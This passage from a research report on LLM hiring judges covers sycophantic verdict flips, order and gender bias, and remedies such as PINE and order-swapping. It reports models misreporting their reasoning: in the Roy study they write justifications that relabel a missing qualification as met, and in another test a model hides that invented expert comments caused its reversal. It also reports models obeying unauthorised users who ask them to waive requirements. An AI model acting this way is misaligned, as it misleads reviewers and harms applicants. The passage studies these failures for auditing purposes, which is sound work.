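Roy and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they could check the reasons against the résumés. In 2,191 cases, a user's request or an instruction in a résumé demanded a different decision from the one the model ordinarily made. The model switched to the demanded decision in 93 of them, and all 93 justifications contained a new fault, compared with only eight of the 2,098 where the decision did not change. In one case, the model relabelled a missing qualification as present, so a reviewer who read just the explanation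 could conclude that the candidate had met the requirement all along.

### Three challenges in a row

A real conversation may contain more than one objection. Dutta and Moharir also sent a doubt challenge, then an authority challenge, then an evidence challenge in the same conversation, and compared each new verdict with the first one.

| After this challenge | Verdicts that differed from the first |
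|---|---|
| Doubt | 10.2% |
| Authority | 39.0% |
| Evidence | 18.6% |

The judge changed its verdict at least once in 27 of the 59 conversations. It ended with a different verdict in 11 of those and returned to its original choice in the other 16. Increasing the pressure did not always lead to more changes.

The challenges always came in the same order, so it is unclear whether the evidence challenge restored the original verdicts or whether any third message would have done so. This is a problem for applicants because their result depends on when the recruiter stops asking, and a recruiter who wants a particular answer can keep objecting until the model gives it.

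### Two experts who did not exist

A claim about experts can be just as effective when it is part of the original request. No More Marking repeated its test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on children's stories but added two invented expert opinions to the prompt. Both experts always preferred the story that teachers had judged weaker. The model changed 75% of its decisions, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%.

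The experts' opinions were in the prompt before the model answered, so this was not a follow-up. The result shows that an authority effect can occur without a visible earlier verdict. The experts were always wrong, so the model could not have benefited from following their opinions.

Changing some of these decisions would have been reasonable if the experts had been real. Suppose the model was 80% confident in one story and two independent experts, each right 70% of the time, preferred the other. Its confidence should fall to:

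(0.8 × 0.3²) / (0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7²) = 0.072 / 0.170 ≈ 42%

The model should switch if competent people really hold the opposing view, but it was wrong to accept two unsupported sentences as evidence that they do. In another test, No More Marking put invented expert comments inside the stories. The model reversed a previously consistent choice and gave a plausible explanation about spelling and grammar that did not mention the comments. A hospital that lets recruiters paste in colleagues' opinions should therefore check where those opinions came from before the model uses them.

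### Requests and rebuttals in 2026

More recent experiments suggest that the problem persists, although none repeats the Dutta test on a hiring verdict. In the closest one, a November 2026 audit by Roy and colleagues, a user without the necessary authority asked four open-weight models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate.

When the prompt contained the hiring rule but did not say who could change it, the models obeyed the user 65% of the time. Adding explicit permission rules reduced this to about 6%, and marking the user's words as a request as well reduced it to about 1%. With both protections, three of the four models still obeyed every request from an authorised user.

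The request was an order that gave no argument, and it came with the résumé, before any verdict. The result is still relevant to a recruiter who relays the finance director's wishes. The model needs information about whether the director is allowed to overrule its verdict, which is a separate question from whether the director is right.

Authors who respond to peer reviews resemble applicants who dispute a rejection. *When AI reviews science* (2026) answered an AI reviewer's criticisms of scientific papers with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. The reviewer raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. The average score rose by 0.53 points, and rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

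Human reviewers also change their scores, but they seem to respond more to content than language models do. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of a large machine-learning conference, found that rebuttals with evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague ones. The study was observational, so stronger papers may simply have had better evidence to offer.

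Follow-up questions to a candidate can also distort a score. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a November study, GPT-5.2 ran and graded exams in a chat, updating its assessment after each turn. When Claude Fable 5 graded the complete transcripts from scratch, it gave exactly the same grade in only 14 of 40 cases (35%).

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 regrade the transcripts from scratch and found that the grading method, not the choice of model, had caused the difference. The original grades were too generous at the top, apparently because the model gave students full credit for points they made only after detailed prompting. A hospital's chatbot could make the same mistake with Joan if it asked her a leading question about the late reports and then credited her with the answer.

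### Does a model stand by a bad decision?

People sometimes keep investing in a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In hiring, a model that recommended a candidate might recommend keeping them at a probation review, even after several months of poor work.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for this in OpenAI's o4-mini, using 6,500 trials based on a classic experiment with people. Playing a finance executive, the model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment.

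| Later performance | Given to a division the model chose | Given to a division the predecessor chose |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

In the human experiment, people increased their commitment most when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly. The model gave slightly less money to its own failing choice than to its predecessor's. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

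This is consistent with the finding that models stick to their own visible answers. Gemma stuck to its answer when it had no new information, whereas o4-mini was given five years of results. A model may hold on to an unsupported verdict but still abandon it when the facts clearly go against it.

Barkett and colleagues also report two conditions with much more escalation, but the evidence for both is weaker. When two models discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one model decided and the other advised. However, the figures for these groups are inconsistent. The researchers report that the average share of the money given to one division was 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but only 48.7% overall. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%.

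In the other condition, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The executive also had a divorce, stock options tied to the division, and a child's college fees to pay. The model gave this division 69% of the money on average. There was no comparison group without these pressures, so the result can't show which of them mattered. The stock options also give the executive a selfish reason to support the division, apart from past commitment.

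An older and broader test, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found only a small effect. It measured 30 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring and 0.48 for framing. This evidence gives employers more reason to worry that a model will abandon a good verdict under pressure than that it will defend a bad hire. However, neither study used a model that is current in late 2026.

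### Correction or capitulation?

A changed verdict can mean the model corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure, and the flip rate counts both. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the two by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, on questions where another model had given a different answer. The follow-up challenge proposed the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and a wrong answer if it was right.

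Some follow-ups gave the full reasoning for the other answer, while others stated only the answer. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side in a new conversation and chose between them.

| How the other answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side in a new conversation | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
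| Follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is ..." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Kim and Khashabi calculate a correction rate by subtracting the percentage of right answers the models abandoned from the percentage of mistakes they corrected. The rate was highest for the side-by-side comparison (24.6 points). The blunt "The answer should be ..." corrected the most mistakes, but its rate was only 17.1 points because it also led the models to abandon three-quarters of their right answers.

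The correction rate describes a test in which about half of the first answers are wrong. A good judge makes fewer mistakes, so it has more right answers to lose. If p is the share of first verdicts that are right, c is the share of right verdicts that a challenge overturns, and i is the share of wrong ones that it corrects, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × i − p × c

Challenging every verdict improves accuracy only if p, the share of verdicts that were correct at first, is below i/(i + c), where i is the share of incorrect verdicts that the challenge corrects and c is the share of correct verdicts that it overturns. That limit is 55% for the blunt message and 64% for the side-by-side comparison. The judges in the first Dutta test initially agreed with people 68% of the time, above their limit of 54/(54 + 45), or about 55%. At those rates, disputing all their verdicts would lower agreement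 by about 13 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that someone challenges every verdict. A recruiter who objects mainly to wrong verdicts will do better, because fewer of the disputed verdicts are right, but one who objects whenever a favourite loses may do worse.

The hospital can also check a single changed verdict side by side, by putting the original reasoning and the recruiter's argument into a new conversation and asking which is stronger. If the model accepts the argument only as a user's reply, the form of the conversation probably influenced it. In seven of the eight models, the same full argument was more persuasive as a follow-up than side by side. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, at 37.6% as a follow-up and 46.1% side by side.

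The models also responded to the quality of an argument, which a count of how often they gave in would not show. Kim and Khashabi had another model score both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 disagreements. On average, the follow-up's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the original's when the follow-up succeeded and 2.58 points lower when it failed.

A judge should respond to relevant information as well as resist pressure. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to revise its verdict after a small change that matters, and a model that ignored every reply would ignore proof that it had misread a date.

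Even a justified change can be too large. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than the evidence justifies. It found that models moved further when a source seemed more reliable, which is sensible up to a point. Reducing sycophancy without making models ignore useful information remains an unsolved problem.

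The hospital could test this with a case whose facts it knows. Suppose the model rejects Joan because of the late reports. In separate conversations, the hospital could ask the model to reconsider, tell it that the finance director disagrees, or give it a payroll record proving that the reports were already late before Joan arrived. It could also give the model an equally long record about something irrelevant. Only the payroll record should remove the objection to Joan. The director's opinion should count for no more than the director's past accuracy justifies. The hospital should run the same test on candidates the model accepts, using both messages that support the verdict and messages that oppose it.

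Roy and colleagues also distinguish between meeting a requirement and having it waived. If a director with the right authority waives a requirement, the candidate can move forward but still lacks the qualification. The model should record this as a waiver. If it writes that the candidate meets the requirement, a later reviewer can't tell whether the evidence changed or someone overruled the requirement.

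## How do order effects compare with gender, race and name bias?

Order effects can disadvantage any applicant, depending on their place in the list, while gender or racial bias affects people because of their group. Several studies have measured both kinds of bias in the same models, and the order effect is usually larger.

### The matched-application test

In a matched-application test, researchers submit applications that differ only in a sign of identity, such as the name, and compare the responses. They first used this method on human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination. In one experiment with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

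With a model judge, a researcher can submit the same file to the same model under both names. If the model answers yes or no, the result is a callback gap, which *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) defines for gender as:

callback gap = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100

When a model compares two candidates, the researcher also has to balance their order. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first of two equal candidates 64% of the time. If the woman always comes first, she wins 64% of the comparisons and the model seems to favour women. If she always comes second, she wins 36% and it seems to favour men. She wins 50% only if she comes first in half of the comparisons.

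A balanced test can measure both effects at once. If g is the advantage of being a woman and p is the advantage of coming first, both in percentage points, and the two simply add up, then:

women's share when listed first = 50 + g + p

women's share when listed second = 50 + g − p

The average of the two is 50 + g, which shows the gender effect alone. Half the difference between them is p.

### Gender and position in the same comparisons

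*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026, PeerJ Computer Science) is the largest test of this kind. It covered 22 models and 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each profession. For each job description, the model chose the better candidate from two CVs for that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then chose again with the names swapped. This produced 30,690 usable decisions.

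| What the CVs showed | Result |
|---|---|
| Male or female names | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Names and a "Gender" field | Woman chosen 58.9% |
| "Candidate A" (the man) and "Candidate B" (the woman) | Candidate A chosen 52.3% |
| The same labels, with men and women alternating between them | No gender difference |
| Pronouns after one candidate's name | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% |
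| Names only, counted by position | First candidate chosen 63.5% |

All 22 models favoured women. Overall, the models chose women more often in all 70 professions, though for carpenters the difference could be due to chance. The preference for women tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were consistently less biased.

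In the first version of Rozado's test with neutral labels, Candidate A was always the man, so a preference for the letter A looked like a preference for men. The apparent preference for men disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels.

Position had about twice as much effect as gender. Being listed first raised a candidate's chance of being chosen to 13.5 percentage points above 50%, and being a woman raised it to 6.9 points above. If the two effects simply add up, a woman would on average be chosen over an equally qualified man about 70% of the time when listed first but only 43% when listed second, even though every model favoured women. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first candidate and one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second.

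Rozado's significance tests treat the choices of women and the choices of men as separate samples, although choosing one means rejecting the other. This makes the test statistics about 1.4 times too large. The main results would remain significant after correction, but some weaker preferences in individual models, such as those for Candidate A, might not.

The CVs were also closely matched, so small biases could more easily decide the result. Thirteen models wrote them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Two other studies also found that position matters more, though by very different amounts. Yin and colleagues found that gender mattered less than position in nearly every comparison, while Vohra and Ravikiran found that coming first in four-candidate rankings mattered at least as much as race.

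### Three decisions about the same applicant

An employer may use a model for several decisions about one person, and the measured bias can differ between those decisions. In November 2026, Keita and colleagues tested three such decisions on 2,484 public résumés from 24 occupational categories. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White.

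All 12 versions had the same work history, education and skills. They differed in four kinds of cue:

- the name and title, such as Mr. or Mrs.
- the pronouns
- a line about memberships and, for some groups, languages
- descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women

Five models evaluated each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In each role, a model received three requests to estimate a salary, each with different instructions, one to suggest ten jobs and one to write a short recommendation. The plan called for 29,808 versions × 5 models × 2 roles × 5 requests = 1,490,400 requests. Each request contained only one candidate, so candidate order could not affect the results.

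When told to use the entire profile, every model gave men a higher average salary in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap was smaller for the senior role in some models and larger in others.

This doesn't show that the models responded to gender alone, because the men's versions also had more assertive descriptions. A real employer might reasonably pay more for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the names and descriptions in 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate in the ordinary recruiter role.

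| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (may be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, a man's name, title and pronouns reliably raised the salary only for Llama, while the male-coded description raised it for all four models. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this test.

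The written recommendations, by contrast, used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men in the full study. But in the 300-résumé test, the name, title and pronouns reliably affected these adjectives in only one of 16 measurements, where the man's recommendation was less assertive. Most of the difference came from the descriptions, partly because the models repeated words from them.

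The job suggestions tilted only slightly towards management jobs for men. GPT-4o-mini's top five suggestions for a man and a woman typically had only two or three titles in common. Gender may not explain all of this difference, because a model can also suggest different jobs when it gets the same résumé twice.

An auditor checking only the salaries would conclude that names matter in three of the four models in the ordinary role, but one checking only the recommendations would find almost no effect. Hospitals and other employers therefore need to test the specific output they use.

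The results for race were less consistent. In the ordinary role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Each group's versions had a different line about memberships, so the models may have been responding to the activities rather than to race. In a separate check, four models identified the White versions as White in only 8% of their answers, mostly because they said they couldn't tell.

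### How an average can hide opposite gaps

A model can treat men and women equally on average but still be biased in most occupations. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, 16 November 2026) found this pattern in résumés that models both wrote and scored. The paper came out of a project that Elass, Gauthier and colleagues presented in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024).

Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, changing only the applicant's gender in the request. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models then scored the applicants and recommended salaries.

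Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and about 2.7% higher where women hold more than 80%. Suppose an employer hires equal numbers of engineers and nurses, and the model scores women 2.7% lower for engineering and 2.7% higher for nursing. The average gap is zero, but female engineers and male nurses are at a disadvantage. Biases towards the first and second candidates cancelled out in the same way in the swap tests.

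The average also depends on which occupations the researcher includes. The same model would seem to favour women in a sample with more nursing jobs and men in one with more engineering jobs. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. It can't be the full explanation, because Rozado found an advantage for women even in male-dominated professions. But both studies found that women did better in occupations with more women. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same when they tested one model on over 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. The same truck driver CV scored higher with a man's name and gender than with a woman's, while a nursing CV scored higher with a woman's.

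In the occupations with the fewest women, the simulated screening in the PNAS study passed women 4.8 percentage points less often than men. If half of the men pass, about one in ten of the women who would have passed at the men's rate is rejected. If only 20% of the men pass, that share rises to about one in four.

The bias came from both the writing and the scoring. The models more often described women as friendly and willing to help. A separate program could identify the intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references. The models also scored the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed. Stanford University (2025) described a similar problem in ChatGPT, which wrote résumés that portrayed women as younger and less experienced, then gave older men the highest ratings.

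The models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average when the researchers stated gender directly. When names were the only indication of gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended more. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that these were controlled experiments in English based on the American labour market, so they don't measure how many real applicants lost jobs or pay.

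### Does ranking reveal bias that scoring hides?

A student project at Texas A&M University found racial and gender gaps when models ranked candidates but almost none when they scored them separately. In *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues gave four models (GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi) identical résumés with typically White or Black names for men and women. White women came first in 40% of the rankings, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and Black men came last in 34.7%. When the models scored each résumé alone, average scores differed by less than one point out of 100 between groups.

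The project's poster does not say whether the researchers varied the order of the names. If White women were often at the top of the list, a preference for names listed first could have produced some of the gap.

Ranking identical résumés also forces a model to put someone first and someone last, while separate scores can be equal. Because the résumés are otherwise the same, the model can only rank them by name, order or chance. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested could declare ties, and they never preferred one candidate over another on name alone. The bias in the student project may therefore have come from the ban on ties as well as from the comparison itself.

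Rozado's study is stronger evidence, because it used 22 models and put each name in both positions. When the models compared two CVs directly, they chose the woman in 56.9% of pairs. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women still scored higher, but by only 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve with no ties, that gap would put the woman ahead in roughly 53% of pairs, so direct comparison roughly doubled the existing bias.

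Rozado also reports that no single model had a significant gender gap in its separate scores. That is hard to reconcile with the very strong result for all the models together, unless the tests on individual models used less of the data.

*FAIRE* (2025) also compared scoring with ranking. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no gender difference in one of the scoring tests, but when it ranked résumés, women had an average rank of 1.38 and men 1.62. If each ranking had two résumés, women came first about 62% of the time. Llama was the most balanced model in the ranking test.

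Scoring candidates separately doesn't always remove the bias. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An et al. with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading models favoured women and gave lower scores to Black men with the same qualifications. The salary gaps that Keita and colleagues found also came from requests with only one candidate. An employer who tests a model with separate scores but uses it to rank people could miss much of the bias. A model that shows no bias in separate scoring for one set of jobs may still show it for another.

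### Applicants who speak well of AI

A model can also favour applicants for their opinions. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one was neutral about it, one was sceptical and one did not mention it. The sceptical version emphasised checking AI's output and keeping people in charge of decisions, without attacking AI.

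Seven models compared versions of the same résumé in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results so that neither version benefited from its position. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won, minus the percentage it lost. If there are no ties, a score of 50 means that version won 75% of its comparisons.

| Model | Trusting against neutral | Trusting against sceptical | No mention of AI against sceptical |
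|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +15 | +51 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +37 | +81 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6 | +55 | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | +56 | +58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +3 | +42 | +6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2 | +45 | +62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16 | +53 | +21 |

All seven models preferred applicants who expressed trust in AI to those who expressed scepticism, but they did not always prefer praise for AI to a neutral mention. They penalised scepticism more consistently than they rewarded enthusiasm. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet and both Gemini models, sceptical applicants would have done much better not to mention AI at all.

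Some of this advantage may reflect a reasonable judgement about skills, since many jobs now involve AI. That explanation is less convincing for chefs and fitness workers, but Mao and colleagues found that résumés mentioning AI had an advantage there too. For Joan Pritchard's accounts job, a habit of checking automated results could well be useful.

Comparing two versions of one résumé also makes the effect look as large as possible, because the versions differ in nothing else. Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect in comparisons between different people. Applicants can change what they write about AI more easily than their gender or race, but those who learn about the preference will have an advantage over those who answer honestly.

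### Is the larger effect the greater injustice?

An order effect can be larger than a gender effect in each decision but do less lasting harm to any one person. Suppose a man applies for 20 jobs, and each time a model chooses between him and an equally qualified woman. With the average effects Rozado found, he can expect to be chosen 8.6 times, about 1.4 fewer than he would be without the gender effect, and so can every other man in his position.

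If the software shuffles the candidates each time, a male applicant will be listed first in about half of the comparisons, and the advantages and disadvantages of position will mostly cancel out. He would have to be listed second in about 15 out of 20 comparisons to lose as many jobs to order as to gender bias. Only about 2% of applicants would be that unlucky, even though position has twice the effect of gender on each decision.

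Gender bias also harms people who may already face the same bias elsewhere, which is one reason discrimination law looks at results for whole groups. The bias was against men in Rozado's test and against women in male-dominated occupations in the PNAS study.

This argument depends on the order being random. If the software sorts applicants alphabetically, the same people will be near the top or bottom every time. Surnames vary between ethnic groups, so an order effect could become an ethnic bias even if the model ignored the names. If one group came first in 60% of pairs, a model with Rozado's average position effect and no group preference would choose that group's candidate 52.7% of the time (0.6 × 63.5% + 0.4 × 36.5%).

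Chance can also lead to group bias in other ways. In the hiring game that Wu and colleagues gave to models, early luck with one member of an invented group affected how the models treated the group's other members.

Random order also doesn't balance out good and bad positions for someone who applies only once, and Joan may never apply for another job like this one. A lottery is a defensible way to choose between two equal candidates, but if Joan is better qualified than her rival, missing the interview because of a shuffle is unfair to her. The hospital also loses, because it ends up with the weaker candidate whether the cause was Joan's gender or her place on the list.

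## What causes these effects, and what reduces them?

Order can affect a verdict because language models process text in one direction and often answer with a label such as "A". The causes of anchoring and sycophancy are less certain, but some remedies are simple.

### Why order enters the calculation

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates those numbers over many layers of calculation. In each layer, tokens take in information from other tokens through a mechanism known as attention. How much token i takes from token j depends on how well two lists of numbers, q<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub>, match:

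weight of j for i = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d) / Σ exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>m</sub> / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum covers every token m up to and including i, so later tokens get no weight. If Joan Pritchard's file comes before her rival's, the model processes hers without any information about the rival, then processes the rival's with hers available. Swapping the files reverses this, so the numbers that represent each candidate change.

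The model also needs information about word order within a sentence. Position encoding provides this by adjusting q and k according to each token's place in the text. The most common version, rotary position embedding (RoPE), tends to give less weight to tokens that are further away.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that one-directional attention and RoPE are the only two parts of a standard model where order matters. To find out which positions each one favours, they gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They compared its normal accuracy with its accuracy when they blocked attention between documents. One-directional attention generally favoured early documents, and RoPE favoured late ones. These opposite effects may help explain why models often do best with material at the beginning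 or end of a prompt.

Attention and position encoding can't explain every order effect. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones, even though its architecture was the same in both cases. Yin and colleagues treat a preference for a place in a list of options as a different kind of bias from the one that attention and position encoding produce. The architecture lets order influence the answer, but what the model has learned probably determines which candidate benefits.

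### The pull of the letter "A"

A model that chooses from a list usually answers with a label, and it may give some labels a higher probability regardless of which candidates they stand for. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* measured this in ChatGLM3-6B, using lists of 15 candidates labelled A to O. Without bias, each letter would get an average probability of about 6.7%, but "A" got 47.4%, "D" got 27.9% and "I" got 0.04%.

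Because "A" was always first, those figures mix the effects of label and position. The researchers separated the two by shuffling the letters and testing a version of the model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on recruitment data. Its preference for first place disappeared, so the letter had caused most of it. The model had also learned to link letters with their usual places, and favoured "A" in first place and "D" in fourth.

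Other models respond to order itself, as the reversed numbering in *Overwhelmed by Choice* showed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), an October study of newer models, found that it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict. The first option was favoured by only 2.1 percentage points, and 82.7% of the combinations of model and question produced the same answer in all 33 runs. The main exception was GPT-5-mini, which favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Employers should therefore test a model with the exact answer format they will use.

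Employers can assign the letters at random for each request at no extra cost, which stops the same applicant from always being "A". An employer with access to the model's probabilities can also divide each letter's probability by its average. Suppose "A" gets 50% for a particular job and "B" gets 10%. If the averages are 47.4% for "A" and 4.2% for "B", the corrected scores are about 1.1 and 2.4, so B ranks above A. This assumes that a letter has the same effect for every candidate.

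Removing the preference for a letter barely helped the original ChatGLM3-6B, because the model was little better than chance at identifying the best candidate. It put the right candidate first in 7.9% of lists without the correction and 8.6% with it, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

### PINE: processing files without a fixed order

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a method called PINE that makes the order of the files irrelevant. It changes the model's calculations in four steps:

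1. It lets every file take information from every other file, in both directions. Within a file, attention stays one-directional, because word order there carries meaning.
2. It calculates how relevant each file is to the one the model is processing, before position encoding has any effect.
3. It assigns positions by relevance. The file being processed goes last, and the most relevant of the others goes next to it.
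4. It repeats this in every layer, and does the same for the words that come after the files, including the answer.

The second step uses the average relevance of a file's words. In early tests, using the total replaced the position bias with a length bias.

None of the four steps uses the order of the files, so reordering the files doesn't change the output. The researchers also tested whether the method is more accurate, using RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows how often six of the models chose the better answer to reasoning questions.

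| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE raises accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases, compared with a random order. But a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed orders, since each pair appears in one or the other. In four of the six rows, it scored lower than both. Across all nine models they tested, PINE's average gain is 7.1 points over the random order but only 3.6 over the halfway mark. With PINE, Qwen 1.5 72B scores 6.9 points below the halfway mark. PINE guarantees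 consistency, but its effect on accuracy is smaller than reported and varies between models.

PINE took about twice as long as normal processing for pairs, or roughly as long as showing each pair in both orders. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long. In a question-answering test, its accuracy was 1.2 points above the average for normal processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. The researchers had not optimised the software for speed, so PINE could probably run faster.

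PINE works only on models whose internal calculations the user can change, so a hospital that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can't install it. It also doesn't address order within each document. If the hospital marked Joan's résumé and reference as separate documents, PINE could make their order irrelevant, but a payroll project at the top of the résumé might still count for more than one at the bottom.

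### A method built for ranking applicants

The talent recommendation study also presents L3TR, a method for choosing from a list of résumés. Only the first ten tokens of each résumé can take information from other résumés, and the model uses these tokens to compare the candidates. The position encoding treats every résumé as if it came straight after the job posting, so the fifteenth résumé is no further from the requirements than the first. The labels are random during training.

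The researchers trained ChatGLM3-6B in this way on data from a recruitment platform, with 29,057 résumés and 1,198 job postings. Each test list contained one résumé that recruiters had approved for the job and 14 chosen at random.

| Method | Approved résumé ranked first | Approved résumé in top five |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B without further training | 7.9% | 35.6% |
| GLM-4, a much larger commercial model | 68.2% | 83.1% |
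| TALLRec, trained to score one résumé at a time | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| L3TR | 81.0% | 88.7% |

To measure position bias, the researchers moved the approved résumé through all 15 places in the list and shuffled the labels. They gave a model 1 point for ranking that résumé first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, then averaged the points for each place. The gap in average points between the best and worst places was 0.014 for L3TR and 0.208 for a model trained on similar lists without L3TR's special design, so ordinary training on hiring data had left a substantial position bias.

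L3TR's advantage is mostly at the top of the list. An employer who interviews five people out of 15 would do almost as well with TALLRec, which evaluates one candidate at a time, so candidate order can't affect it. The other 14 candidates were random, and most were probably easy to rule out. Joan's last four would be much harder to separate. The recruiters' approvals served as the right answers, so the model could learn any prejudices that influenced them.

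The 81.0% includes the letter correction and a step that sorts the résumés by how closely their words match the job posting. Without these additions, the figure is 79.5%. The sorting relies on a model's preference for early candidates instead of removing it, and it raised the untrained model's success rate from 7.9% to 22.8%. It would also help applicants who copied phrases from the posting, because they would be placed earlier in the list and benefit from that preference.

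Evaluating 15 résumés in one list takes a modest number of tokens, about 18,600, since an average résumé in the data has 1,214 tokens and an average job posting has 352. Scoring the same résumés separately takes about 23,500 because the posting is repeated 15 times. Training takes more resources, as it requires an open model, suitable hardware and a large record of past hiring decisions.

Chu, Wang and colleagues also propose a training method in *Towards Order Fairness*. They object to searching for a good order when the model is used, because the search takes extra computation and leaves the underlying bias in place.

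### Swapping and averaging

An employer who can't change the model can still change what it receives. To compare Joan with a rival, the hospital would:

1. send both files with Joan first, then send them again in a new conversation with the rival first;
2. ask for a score for each candidate and repeat both orders several times;
3. average each candidate's scores, giving the two orders equal weight;
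4. choose the candidate with the higher average, or declare a tie if the gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

Suppose the model's scores would be 7.4 for Joan and 7.1 for her rival, but whoever comes first gets an extra 0.5.

| Order | Joan | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan first | 7.9 | 7.1 | Joan ahead by 0.8 |
| Rival first | 7.4 | 7.6 | Rival ahead by 0.2 |
| Average | 7.65 | 7.35 | Joan ahead by 0.3 |

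Each candidate gets the bonus once, so it cancels out and the original gap of 0.3 remains. If the model had named only a winner, each candidate would have won once and the hospital would have seen a tie.

The bonus cancels out completely only if it is the same for both candidates. If Joan gains p<sub>J</sub> from coming first and her rival gains p<sub>R</sub>, then:

average gap = original gap + (p<sub>J</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>)/2

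If p<sub>J</sub> = 0.2 and p<sub>R</sub> = 1.0, Joan's lead of 0.3 becomes a deficit of 0.1. Unequal bonuses are plausible because Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position depends on the candidates' quality.

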